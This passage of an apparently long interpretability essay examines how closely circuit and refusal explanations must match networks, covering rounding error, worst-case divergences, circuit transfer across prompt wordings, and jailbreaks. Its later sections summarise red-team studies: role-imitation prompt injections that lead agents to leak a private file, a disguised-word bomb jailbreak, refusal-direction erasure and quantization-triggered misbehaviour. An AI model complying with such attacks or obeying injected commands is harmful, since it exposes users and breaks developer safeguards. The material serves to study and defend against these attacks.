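The tool's own rounding limits how small a difference it can detect. For the quantized versions, it saves the float16 logits in a compressed form, so comparing the float16 model with its own saved logits gives 0.00055 nats rather than zero, which is a large share of the 8-bit figure. Even the comparison of bfloat16 with float16 includes some slightly negative values, down to −0.00006, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. The effect of rounding can serve as a yardstick only if the measurement error is smaller than that effect.

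Current explanations are far from this limit. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran their decomposed language model with the unimportant parts at random strengths, its loss rose by 0.13 nats, about 5,000 times the average divergence between Llama 3's two 16-bit versions. The gaps measured for published circuits can reach several nats, or about 100,000 times the effect of the last float16 rounding step. On the table's scale, an explanation that misses by 2 nats matches the network about as well as a 1-bit version does. These comparisons are rough because they involve different models and inputs, but no plausible correction would close a gap of this size, so the difference between float16 and float32 does not explain why existing circuits fail to match their networks.

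The same check can be done on the John and Mary circuit with the logit difference instead of the KL divergence. The circuit's average logit difference between the two names is 0.46 lower than the network's. This is about 29 times the most that rounding the final logits to float16 could change the difference. Averaging over thousands of sentences also partly cancels the rounding errors, but not the circuit's shortfall.

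An average divergence as small as the one between Llama 3's two number formats would be strong evidence about ordinary behaviour, but it can hide a rare failure. Suppose an explanation matches the network perfectly except on one token in 200,000, where it misses by 5 nats. Its average divergence is 0.000025 nats, the same as Llama 3's between formats. But the two formats never differed by more than about 0.012 nats on any token, so researchers should compare the largest mismatches as well as the averages.

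Even the maximum depends on the inputs tested. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, searched for harmful requests that a model refuses in one format and answers in another, and found them for most of the requests they tried on each of four open models. The search gives little evidence of how often this happens in normal use, but it shows that a change of format is not harmless on every input.

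Rounding error is also a poor upper limit for *ε*. An explanation that is off by 0.03 nats, as a 4-bit version of the model is, might be accurate enough to show why the model refuses a request. A match closer than rounding error is meaningless, but researchers still have to decide how much more error their purpose allows.

### When rounding does the computing

In some networks, rounding is part of how the network works, so an explanation that leaves it out is false. This differs from the cases so far, where rounding was a disturbance that an explanation could leave out.

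OpenAI showed in 2017 that floating-point arithmetic can make a network of only linear layers nonlinear. In exact arithmetic, a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single one, because its matrices can be multiplied together into one matrix. A linear function *f* must satisfy *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). But float32 has a smallest normal number *t*, about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, and many systems replace anything smaller with zero to save time. If a layer multiplies its input by 1, an input of 0.6*t* becomes 0, so processing two such inputs separately and adding the results gives 0, while processing their sum gives 1.2*t*.

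This underflow acts a little like a ReLU, and the OpenAI network used it to recognise handwritten digits better than a truly linear network could. Ordinary training would not have found this use of underflow, because it calculates gradients as though the layers were linear. OpenAI instead used an evolutionary method, which tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that improve the result. An explanation that multiplied the matrices together would be algebraically correct, but it would be wrong about this network because it would describe one that performs worse.

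Rounding can also undermine proofs. Some programs verify that a network's output stays within safe limits for every input in a certain range, but they may treat its arithmetic as exact. Suppose part of a network computes (*x* + 2048) − 2048. In exact arithmetic this equals *x*, so for *x* = 1 a verifier would calculate 1. In float16, 2049 rounds to 2048, so the network calculates 0. A proof applies to the network as it actually runs only if it allows for this rounding. Researchers have exploited such gaps to find inputs that break a network's supposedly proven guarantees.

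Someone can also deliberately train a model to behave well at full precision and misbehave once quantized. A faithful explanation of the original model could then be dangerously misleading about the quantized version that people use.

Number format can also unintentionally change the outputs of ordinary models. Some of the Qwen models that Du and colleagues tested gave different answers in bfloat16 and float16 on every prompt, and one always diverged at the first token. The researchers suspect that training in bfloat16 left these models with weights or activations that float16 handles badly. For example, an activation of 100,000 is within bfloat16's range but exceeds float16's largest number and becomes infinity. If so, the difference between the two versions comes from a malfunction in one of them, and it would be a mistake to use that difference as the standard for an acceptable explanation.

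### How to tell whether precision matters

An explanation can ignore numerical precision when changing the precision affects neither the behaviour being explained nor its causes. Researchers can check the behaviour by running the network on the same text in its usual format and in float32, then measuring the KL divergence between the two outputs at every token. They can separate arithmetic error from error in the weights by doing this once with the same stored weights in both runs and once with the weights converted as well. If the divergence stays tiny and the top token changes only where the leading tokens were nearly tied, rounding is only a small disturbance. By contrast, OpenAI's linear network relies on underflow for its extra ability, and would lose that ability in a format that can represent much smaller numbers.

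Checking the causes requires interventions. Du and colleagues took 34 prompts on which TinyLlama's next token differed between formats, and copied activations from the float16 run into the bfloat16 run, an interchange intervention in which the source is the same input in another format. Copying an activation from one of the earlier layers changed the token to the float16 choice only about 36% of the time, compared with 65% for the last layer and 71% for the rescaling step after it. Most of these disagreements therefore depended on arithmetic near the end of the network, as one would expect if the two versions compute nearly the same result and then round it differently. If copying a middle activation had almost always switched the token, that would have suggested that the formats were already computing something different by then.

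Raising the precision of only part of the network is a less reliable check. Recomputing the final logits in float32 whenever the top two were nearly tied increased agreement on TinyLlama's maths answers from 41% to 63%. Also using float32 for the preceding rescaling step lowered agreement to 44%. Du and colleagues think the wider change creates a third version of the network, with its own near-ties and divergences, so lower agreement after such a change does not mean that the extra step is part of the mechanism.

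The most direct way to check a circuit is to repeat the original ablations in both float16 and float32. If the same heads matter and the circuit falls short of the full model by about the same amount, the explanation applies to both versions, even if they sometimes output different words. If a head matters in only one format, either the two versions use different mechanisms or one of them has a fault.

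## Which inputs count: averages, worst cases and the choice of dataset

A tolerance *ε* can limit either the average mismatch or the mismatch on each input. Let *D*(*x*) be the KL divergence between the network's output and the explanation's output on an input *x*. A claim of faithfulness could then mean any of the following:

- *D*(*x*) is at most *ε* on average.
- *D*(*x*) is at most *ε* on all but a small share of inputs, such as 1%.
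- *D*(*x*) is at most *ε* on every input.

The last claim implies the other two, but an explanation with a low average error can still fail badly on rare inputs. If one input in 10,000 has an error of 10 nats, it adds only 0.001 nats to the mean, yet on that input the explanation may give the network's preferred token a probability about 22,000 times too low.

The average KL divergence does limit how many inputs can have large errors, because a KL divergence is never negative. If the mean is *m*, the share of inputs with a divergence of *t* or more is at most *m*/*t*. With a mean of 0.001 nats, for example, at most one input in 10,000 can have a divergence of 10 nats or more. An average logit difference gives no such limit, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

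All of these claims also depend on what the test set contains. GPT-2 small was 79.7% accurate on John and Mary sentences, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* shows that its accuracy depended heavily on which object changed hands. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys", but on only 19 of the 255 prompts about seven other objects. Without the keys, its accuracy would have been 92.5%. The model has a feature for cryptographic keys that was active on the keys prompts and almost silent on the rest, but removing it did not help.

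Other researchers would not have noticed this, because their sentences don't mention keys. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the objects ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack, and only "drink" is on both lists.

An average can also hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the network's rare mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) studies whether circuits explain model errors. The model in that study preferred the wrong name on 463 of 42,584 training prompts. A circuit that always preferred the right name would agree with the model on 98.9% of these prompts while reproducing none of its mistakes.

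### A million pairs of sentences

Most earlier tests of circuits measured average performance. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) instead looked for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst. The first was the John and Mary circuit, and the second was the circuit that predicts argument names in Python documentation. The third was the circuit that completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 94.

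For each task, they sampled 1,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 "corrupted" inputs. They paired every ordinary input with every corrupted one, which gave a million pairs. For each pair, they replaced the activations on every connection outside the circuit with those from the corrupted input, then measured the KL divergence of the resulting output from the full model's output.

This pairing was looser than in the original tests of the circuits. In those tests, the corrupted sentence in the John and Mary task kept the place and object of the ordinary one, so only the names differed. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also ran a million pairs under the original rules. The table gives both sets of results in nats.

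| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| John and Mary | Original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Python documentation | Original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

They defend the looser pairing by citing the published explanation, in which the model finds the right name without using the place or the object. If that explanation is right, changing the place and the object outside the circuit should not hurt performance. This is a fair test of the explanation, but a stricter one than the circuit's discoverers used.

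The figures for the looser pairing should also be treated with some caution. In one of the ten worst pairs for the John and Mary circuit, both the model and the circuit rank "Erica" first, and the circuit gives it a logit of 17.19 and the next word 15.93. A divergence of around 1 nat would fit these logits, but the paper reports 13.35. The greater-than circuit's maximum of 5.31 is similarly hard to reconcile with its logits. The outputs listed for the original pairing fit their divergences much better, so those results are safer to rely on.

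Even here, the average reveals little about the worst cases. The John and Mary circuit's largest divergence from the full model was 15 times the mean. In one bad case, the prompt said that Stephen and Jacob had fun at the house and that Jacob gave a necklace to somebody. The full model predicted "Stephen" as the recipient, while the circuit predicted "Jacob" with high confidence.

Many of the worst sentences involved romantic objects. Under the looser pairing, six of the ten worst pairs were about a kiss or a necklace. This is weak evidence by itself, since four of the six used the same sentence about Erica and Justin. In all ten pairs, the right answer was also a woman's name, while the corrupted sentence had only names usually given to men. But under the original pairing, seven of the ten listed failures involved a kiss or a necklace, and the right answers included both men and women. These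 two objects make up a quarter of the object list, so we would expect two or three by chance.

When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the pairs by object, the circuit again did especially badly on the two romantic objects, and also on some other combinations of object and place. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences but active in romantic ones. They did not identify these parts.

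The documentation circuit's failures had a more specific cause. Seven of its ten worst pairs under the looser pairing used the same corrupted input, a function with an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even when the function it was meant to describe had no such argument.

The greater-than circuit was the most reliable. In its ten worst cases under the looser pairing, its top token always matched the model's. Those cases also followed a predictable pattern. The ordinary input had a late year, such as 1694, which leaves only five valid answers, while the corrupted input had a year ending in 01, which leaves 98. The replacement activations therefore pull the circuit towards many numbers that are too low.

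### How many samples a percentile needs

Estimating a percentile takes far fewer than a million pairs. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,282 independent samples are enough to put an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence and a margin of 0.01. The margin means that researchers sort the divergences and read off the value 96% of the way up, which is the 1,231st, instead of the value at 95%. This bound is too low only if at least 1,231 of the samples happen to fall below the true 95th percentile, when the expected number is about 1,218. In general, for the *p*-th percentile, *n* samples and a margin of *m*, the bound holds with probability

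Pr(*B* < ⌈(*p* + *m*)*n*⌉),

where *B* has a binomial distribution with *n* trials and probability *p*, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The shape of the distribution of divergences doesn't matter.

Bounding a higher percentile requires more samples. A bound on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 requires 31,236 samples. The million pairs from the looser test are not independent, because each sentence appears in 1,000 of them. Cautiously counting them as 1,000 samples gives about 92% confidence for the 95th percentile.

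No number of samples can bound the maximum in this way. If *n* random inputs produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 inputs without a failure, and a rate of one in a billion takes about 3 billion. Methods for estimating rare outputs may need fewer samples, but a claim about every input requires checking them all or proving the claim. Checking them all is feasible for a small set, such as the 16.8 million inputs of the networks that find the largest of four numbers, but infeasible for every text that someone might give a language model.

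### Simplified models on new inputs

A percentile also describes only the distribution that the samples came from. Before these tests of circuits, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues had found a similar problem with another kind of explanation in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained transformers on controlled tasks, including balanced parentheses and code completion, and held out some kinds of input to test how the models generalized. They then simplified the trained models, for example by keeping only the few directions along which the activations varied most.

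The simplified models matched the originals better on inputs like those in training than on the new kinds of input. This would make sense if the removed directions hardly varied across the training inputs but matter on the new ones. For example, a model might use an extra direction only for parentheses nested more deeply than in any training example.

Some simplified models failed where the originals generalized correctly, but others generalized better than the originals. The second kind of mismatch is just as unfaithful, because a reader who studied the simplified model would conclude that the original had learned a general rule when it had not.

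### A circuit for a task or for a dataset

Circuits can have the same problem when only the wording of a task changes. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 versions of four tasks and looked for a separate circuit for each. The tasks were the John and Mary task, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and recalling which object is in which box. They used GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, leaving out tasks that a model could not do. Each circuit contained the 5% of connections that mattered most on 600 prompts, as measured by Hanna and colleagues' integrated-gradients method.

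The table gives some of the normalised faithfulness scores for GPT-2 small, where a score of 1 matches the full model. "Right name first" means the right answer comes before the other name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The passive version ends with "John was given drink by", and the letter version uses "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names.

| Circuit found on | Right name first | Right name second | Passive | Letters | Three people |
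|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name first | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Right name second | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Passive | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Three people | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task versions that differed in only one aspect. They counted a circuit from one version as failing to transfer if it did worse on the other version than that version's own circuit, by more than the choice of test prompts could explain. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In all three models, neither circuit transferred when the change was from names to letters.

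The largest failures were in the task with boxes. The circuit found on prompts about the first of eight objects scored 0.27 when Qwen2.5 7B was asked about the last object, while the circuit found on prompts about the last object scored 0.93.

Some researchers argue that each circuit should describe a mechanism, rather than a task or dataset. Researchers normally decide in advance which prompts belong together, then average each connection's importance over all of them to get a single circuit. If the model uses two mechanisms on those prompts, no step in this procedure would reveal it.

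To demonstrate this, Rai and colleagues ran the method on a dataset that was half addition and half boxes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the boxes circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two circuits seem to be different mechanisms. But the circuit from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. About 28% of its connections were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the boxes circuit. A circuit's good score on a dataset therefore does not show that the network handles all of the dataset in the same way.

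Their alternative is to group prompts by which connections matter for each one, then find a circuit for each group. When neither circuit in a pair had transferred, the grouping mostly separated the two versions. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

The 86 one-way transfers are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other or that the two may partly overlap. The search may also have found a better circuit for one version than for the other. The table supports this third explanation, because the circuit found with the right name second scored 0.85 on passive sentences, while the circuit found on those sentences scored only 0.52. A mechanism specific to passive sentences would not explain why the circuit found on them scored lower.

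Their allowance for chance also covered only the test prompts, not the prompts used to find the circuits. Circuits found for the same version from two separate halves of the data shared 58% of the connections that appeared in either. Circuits that failed to transfer in both directions typically shared 45%. Different wordings therefore account for only part of the difference between circuits.

### Circuits that carry over

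Some circuits in the same experiments clearly did transfer to other inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit found on sums such as "10 + 50 =" scored 1.00 on questions such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?". The circuit found on the questions scored 0.90 on the sums, close to the 0.93 scored by the sums' own circuit. The two circuits shared only 35% of their connections, less than most of the pairs that failed to transfer. Circuits for repeated sequences also transferred between different lengths in every case.

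*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varies the vocabulary of the inputs instead of their wording. In its main task, a model must repeat a word that followed the same five words earlier in the text. The words came from four frequency bands, from uncommon to very common. In five Pythia models, the researchers extracted three circuits for each band and three for a mixture of the bands. The circuits differed between bands, but the connections specific to one band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

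The researchers checked that their tests could detect real differences. They trained small networks to follow different rules after different cues, and confirmed by ablation that each network used different parts for each rule. The same tests then found circuits that differed in both function and structure. This makes the lack of a difference between rare and common words more convincing, but it doesn't show that circuits would also carry over from active to passive sentences.

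The paper reviews earlier work that comes closer to testing a change of wording. Researchers found similar circuits for subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish in Google's Gemma 2B, including a shared direction for singular and plural. But they extracted only one circuit per language, so they could not tell how much the circuits would vary within a language.

### Can local explanations be joined?

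Some researchers have concluded that explanations should be local, covering one prompt or a family of similar prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt, using 15 wordings of the John and Mary task in both name orders. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarises the result by saying that prompts fall into families with systematically different circuits, in GPT-2 small and two other models. A Name Mover Head can receive different signals in different families while still copying a name to the output.

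This supports a modest version of the local view, in which a single wiring diagram for the task would be wrong for some prompts. More general claims may still be true. For example, "This head copies the name that the others leave uninhibited" may hold for every family of prompts, even if each family needs a separate account of how the signal reaches the head. Whether the explanation is local therefore depends on the level of description.

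The stronger version is that every explanation is local, so a new kind of input always needs a new one. The failures on letters and romantic objects fit this view, but incomplete circuits or an unreliable search for circuits would explain them equally well. The successful transfers on the addition task are evidence against it, at least for that task.

An easy way to combine local circuits is to keep every connection that any of them uses. If two circuits each contain 5% of the connections and share 45% of those that appear in either, the combined circuit contains 2 × 5%/1.45, or about 6.9%, which is not much larger. But a combined circuit is only a list of parts, and a general explanation must also cover which parts matter for a given input and why. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new prompt to one of their groups.

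Researchers could settle this for a particular task by finding circuits on some wordings, writing a rule for which circuit applies when, and testing the rule on held-out wordings. They would need to repeat the search several times for each wording to avoid mistaking variation in the search for a difference in the network. They should also report the worst mismatches.

Researchers could also track the size of the combined circuit as they add wordings. If it stopped growing after 10 or 20, the model would be handling later wordings with parts already found. If it grew with every new wording, even after repeated searches, the local view would look much stronger.

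Interchange interventions could show whether two local explanations share more than a list of parts. In the John and Mary task, researchers could choose one sentence with names and one with letters, such that the model has to avoid opposite positions in the two. They could then copy the S-Inhibition Heads' signal about which position to avoid from the sentence with names into the one with letters. If the model switched from "X" to "Y" as predicted, and the swap also worked in the other direction, the two circuits would share a variable at that point. If the swap worked between sentences with names but never between names and letters, the explanations would have to stay separate there.

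## Whether an explanation must cover jailbreaks and prompt injection

People write jailbreaks and prompt injections to make deployed chat models and agents misbehave. A dataset of ordinary prompts contains few such inputs, and the John and Mary sentences used to study GPT-2 small include none. Researchers therefore have to decide whether an explanation must hold for these inputs too.

A jailbreak gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and the attacker is usually the user. In a prompt injection, somebody else hides instructions in material the model is processing, such as a web page or an email, and the user is usually the victim.

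In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found leading models vulnerable to both jailbreaks and prompt injection. They attacked six OpenAI models with text that imitates a trusted source. On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, plain requests and standard jailbreaks worked at most 4% of the time, though some of these figures are OpenAI's own. The imitation worked more than 80% of the time on three of the models and 17–52% of the time on the three versions of GPT-5. In a second experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send a private file to an outsider. Ordinary injections mostly failed, but adding the imitation raised the success rate to 56–70% on every model. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, so the results are not evidence about systems released since.

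### What an explanation of refusal has to cover

Suppose researchers explain how a model refuses harmful requests, and then somebody finds a jailbreak that works. On one view, the explanation was false even before the jailbreak was found. The same weights produce both the refusals and the harmful answer, so both are behaviours of the network, and it is false to say without qualification that the model refuses harmful requests. Anyone who wants to predict behaviour on arbitrary inputs, as Sharkey and colleagues do, has to accept something like this view.

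The opposing view is that an explanation of a task need not cover anything outside that task. For example, nobody objects to the John and Mary circuit because it cannot add. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, although they do not defend the view in general. To find features involved in refusal, they compared harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. They left out harmful requests that the model answered, including successful jailbreaks, because they wanted to study refusal where it works properly. This is a sensible way to find out what refusal looks like inside a model, but features chosen this way may not help distinguish harmful requests that the model will refuse from those it will answer.

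Whether an explanation must cover jailbreaks and prompt injection depends largely on how researchers word the task. A jailbreak is still a harmful request, so an explanation of "how the model refuses harmful requests" covers it and gets it wrong. Narrowing the task to "plainly worded harmful requests" excludes jailbreaks. Similarly, a web page with a hidden command is still a web page, so an explanation of how the model summarises web pages must cover it. Researchers can choose the narrower wording, as long as nobody then uses the explanation to support the broader claim.

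The narrow wording is good enough for some purposes. A company might want to know why its model refuses so many innocent questions about medicine. Attacks are a small part of that problem, and an explanation that ignored them could still help the company fix it.

In a safety case, an explanation that leaves out the prompts that get past a model's training can't support a claim that the model is safe from misuse. Even if very few such prompts exist, an attacker who knows one can choose it every time. Developers who want to repair the weakness also need to know what causes it.

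Attacks can be useful even to researchers who only want to understand refusal. In ordinary prompts, harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together, so it is hard to tell which one a feature tracks. In a successful jailbreak, the request is harmful but the model doesn't refuse it, which helps researchers tell the two apart.

The broad view has a practical limit, since an explanation that covered every possible input might have to be as large as the network. Bushnaq and colleagues faced a similar problem with ablations and proposed covering the ones that people would realistically make. By that standard, the test set should include known kinds of jailbreak and prompt injection, because people use them often, but it might not need to include a string of symbols that nobody could find without an impractically large search.

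### Omitted and invented weaknesses

An explanation can be wrong about attacks by predicting that the network will refuse when it actually complies, which misses a real weakness, or that it will comply when it actually refuses, which implies a weakness the network doesn't have.

An explanation that leaves out a network's weakness gives false reassurance. If it instead describes a weakness the network doesn't have, developers may waste effort trying to fix it, and the explanation has missed whatever makes the network refuse. If somebody ran a readable replacement instead of the original network, as Goh imagined, attackers could exploit that weakness in the replacement.

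Counting both kinds of error requires some care. Suppose people attack a model 100 times and succeed 20 times. Someone who always predicts refusal is right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the network, but misses all 20 successful attacks. The table compares this strategy with two invented explanations, A and B.

| Prediction | Successes found (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
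|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refusal | 0 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Explanation A | 15 | 10 | 85% | 81% |
| Explanation B | 18 | 22 | 76% | 81% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successful attempts and the share of failed attempts that the explanation predicts. For A, these are 15/20 and 70/80. Always predicting refusal gets 0% and 100%, which average 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

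Explanation B is less accurate than always predicting refusal, yet it correctly predicts 18 of the 20 successful attacks. A misses five successful attacks and wrongly predicts ten, while B misses two and wrongly predicts 22, so which explanation is better depends on which kind of error is worse.

An explanation may also give a probability of success for each attempt. Researchers can then score it by the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better. Giving every attempt a 20% chance of success scores 0.50 nats. If A gives a 60% chance to the 25 attempts it flags and a 7% chance to the others, it scores 0.35 nats.

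Even a good score may require no information about the inside of the network. Suppose 25 of the 100 attempts are of one kind, and 17 of the 20 successes are among them. Someone who knew only the kind of attack could predict success for those 25 and refusal for the rest, with a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, which is higher than that of either explanation.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicting instructions, such as when the developer asks for one format and the user asks for another. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict which instruction Llama 3.1 8B would obey. Its balanced accuracy was 97%. A classifier given only which conflict it was, how each side phrased its instruction and who asked for what reached 80%. The activations therefore added 17 points to what these facts already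 predicted, although the probe scored 47 points above guessing.

### From one refusal direction to many

The best-known account of refusal attributes it to a single direction in a model's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

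One can estimate such a direction by averaging a model's activations over harmful prompts and subtracting their average over harmless ones. If *r* is the result, scaled to length 1, and *x* is an activation vector, the two interventions are

erase: *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*

add: *x* + *αr*,

where *α* sets the strength. If *r* points along the first coordinate, for example, erasing it turns (3, 4) into (0, 4).

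On this account, a model refuses when its activations point far enough along *r*, and a jailbreak works by preventing this. The interventions are good evidence that the direction affects refusal. However, the account leaves out which prompts will keep the activations away from *r*, so nobody can use it to predict whether an attack will work before running the model.

Later work also found a more complicated geometry. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. It found cones with up to five dimensions in every model it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone here contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions with no negative weights.

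Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Explaining these jailbreaks as a failure to recognise harm would correctly predict that the model complies, but the explanation would be false.

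Joad and colleagues compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds included refusing to help with crimes, declining requests that a text model cannot carry out, and asking for missing information. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of about 53 to 66 degrees), and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

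Yet adding any of the directions had much the same effect. At the strengths reported for Gemma 2 9B, adding a direction made the model refuse 92–100% of harmful prompts and 93–100% of harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection or a plain statement of confusion. This experiment cannot show how the model normally decides which requests to refuse, although a direction that makes it refuse almost everything can still be a real part of the mechanism.

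Erasing directions gave a less uniform result. In Gemma, erasing a direction found from a single kind of refusal turned at most 14% of refusals in a mixed test set into answers, while erasing one found from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81%. As with circuits, the direction researchers find depends on the prompts they use. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a core of features, which more specialised features supplement.

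In 2026, researchers discovered refusal features that stay inactive until someone suppresses earlier ones, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. An explanation that omits these features would wrongly predict that an attack succeeds by suppressing the main refusal features, when the dormant ones would take over.

### The graph of one jailbreak

Directions summarise many prompts at once, while an attribution graph, like those of Ameisen and colleagues, covers one prompt in detail. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

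The researchers first studied how the model refuses when someone asks directly how to make a bomb. Features for bombs and features for making things together activate features for dangerous requests. These activate features for harmful requests in general, which lead to a refusal. The general features were rare in transcoders trained only on ordinary text. The researchers suspect that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm from such text, and that later training connects them to a general category of harmful requests.

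The jailbreak makes the same request but disguises the word "bomb", so that the model has to put it together from pieces. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the word, gave some information and then stopped. In the graph, the pieces influence the output separately and never activate a feature for a bomb, so the refusal features had nothing to respond to at that stage. Looking inside the model helped here, because the output alone suggested that the model had identified the word before writing it and complied anyway.

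The graph is much less informative about why the model didn't refuse immediately after writing the word. An attribution graph contains only active features, so it cannot show why the refusal features stayed largely inactive. The researchers looked at these features separately and found two that were active, at about 30% and 10% of their level for the direct request. They suspected that the model had connected the conversation with bombs but not yet with *making* one, because its attention heads had failed to combine the two.

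To test this, they activated a feature for making a bomb just after the model had written the word "bomb". At ten times the feature's usual strength, the harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse at once. Activating more general features for the word never raised the probability of refusal above 6%. This supports their hypothesis, although ten times the usual strength is far outside the normal range.

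The graph also gave an incomplete account of the model's late refusal, which it connects to features that track the structure of the text. When the researchers switched these features off but held the attention patterns fixed, the model refused even more directly. When they let the attention patterns change, it kept complying. The most important part of the mechanism therefore seems to run through attention, which the graph leaves out.

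The researchers did make one successful prediction from the explanation: they used the graph to choose a change to the prompt, which made the jailbreak somewhat more effective. But the new prompt was a variation on the attack they had already studied, and they warn that the mechanism may not generalise to other jailbreaks. They also think that if they examined a model with their methods and found nothing wrong, this would be only very modest evidence that it was safe.

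### A jailbreak that failed

A month later, in work presented as preliminary, the same team described an attempt that the model refused (Anthropic, *Circuits Updates*, 2025). The attempt made the same request but disguised the word differently.

According to the earlier explanation, the model complies unless it recognises that the request is about making a bomb. In the new graph, features for bombs were active, but the researchers found none that seemed specific to making one. The explanation therefore implied that the model would comply. The model refused, so the explanation attributed to it a weakness it does not have.

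The new graph gave the word "make" little importance, which suggested that changing it should not matter. The researchers replaced it with "detect", which makes the request harmless, and the model still refused. This disguise made the model more likely to refuse than a direct request did. The researchers had expected the likelihood of refusal to be lower than for the direct request but higher than for the successful jailbreak, and they discovered their mistake only because of the graph.

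They still could not explain the refusal. When they traced the harmful-request features back, they mostly reached error nodes, which stand for what the transcoder failed to reproduce. The disguise may resemble attacks that the model learned to refuse during training, but they found no direct evidence of this. Each graph correctly predicted the effect of a change to its own prompt, but the general rule drawn from the first graph failed on the next attack.

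The published examples of what activates each feature were also misleading. They came from a limited open-source dataset, which made some features look specific to bomb-making. The researchers had labelled the features using a different dataset, and more varied prompts confirmed that these features respond more broadly. One was more active on a username containing the letters "bomb" than on a request for instructions. Someone who relied on the published examples would mispredict which prompts the model refuses.

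*Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs*, from the security company Zenity Labs, applies attribution graphs to two small open models. For an injected instruction in Qwen3-4B, only 45% of the influence on the output started at the words of the prompt, and the rest at error nodes. Doubling five features made the model comply fully, and tripling another group made it refuse outright. But in several graphs the author found no clear connection between the features near the input and those near the output, and drew no firm conclusions.

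### Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism

If all jailbreaks worked in the same way, an explanation of one might predict the others. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found some support for this idea. They extracted a direction from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make other classes less effective. They thought this might mean that the different classes work through similar internal mechanisms.

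Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested the idea more directly. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and gave the resulting prompts to five open models. They then trained probes on a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict whether an attempt would succeed. Half of the attempts in the training data succeeded, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

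When the test included the same kinds of attack as the training data, accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. The researchers then trained probes on the ten most successful attacks, leaving out one at a time. On the omitted attack, average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and many individual probes did worse than guessing. The best averages, 74–79%, all came from one model that had no specific safety training. For the other four models, no average was higher than 64%.

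The features that the probes found do affect the models' behaviour, even though they do not predict which new kinds of attack will work. Shifting activations in the direction that a non-linear probe associated with successful attacks raised average compliance with plain harmful requests from 21% to 41%, and shifting them in the opposite direction lowered it to about 5%.

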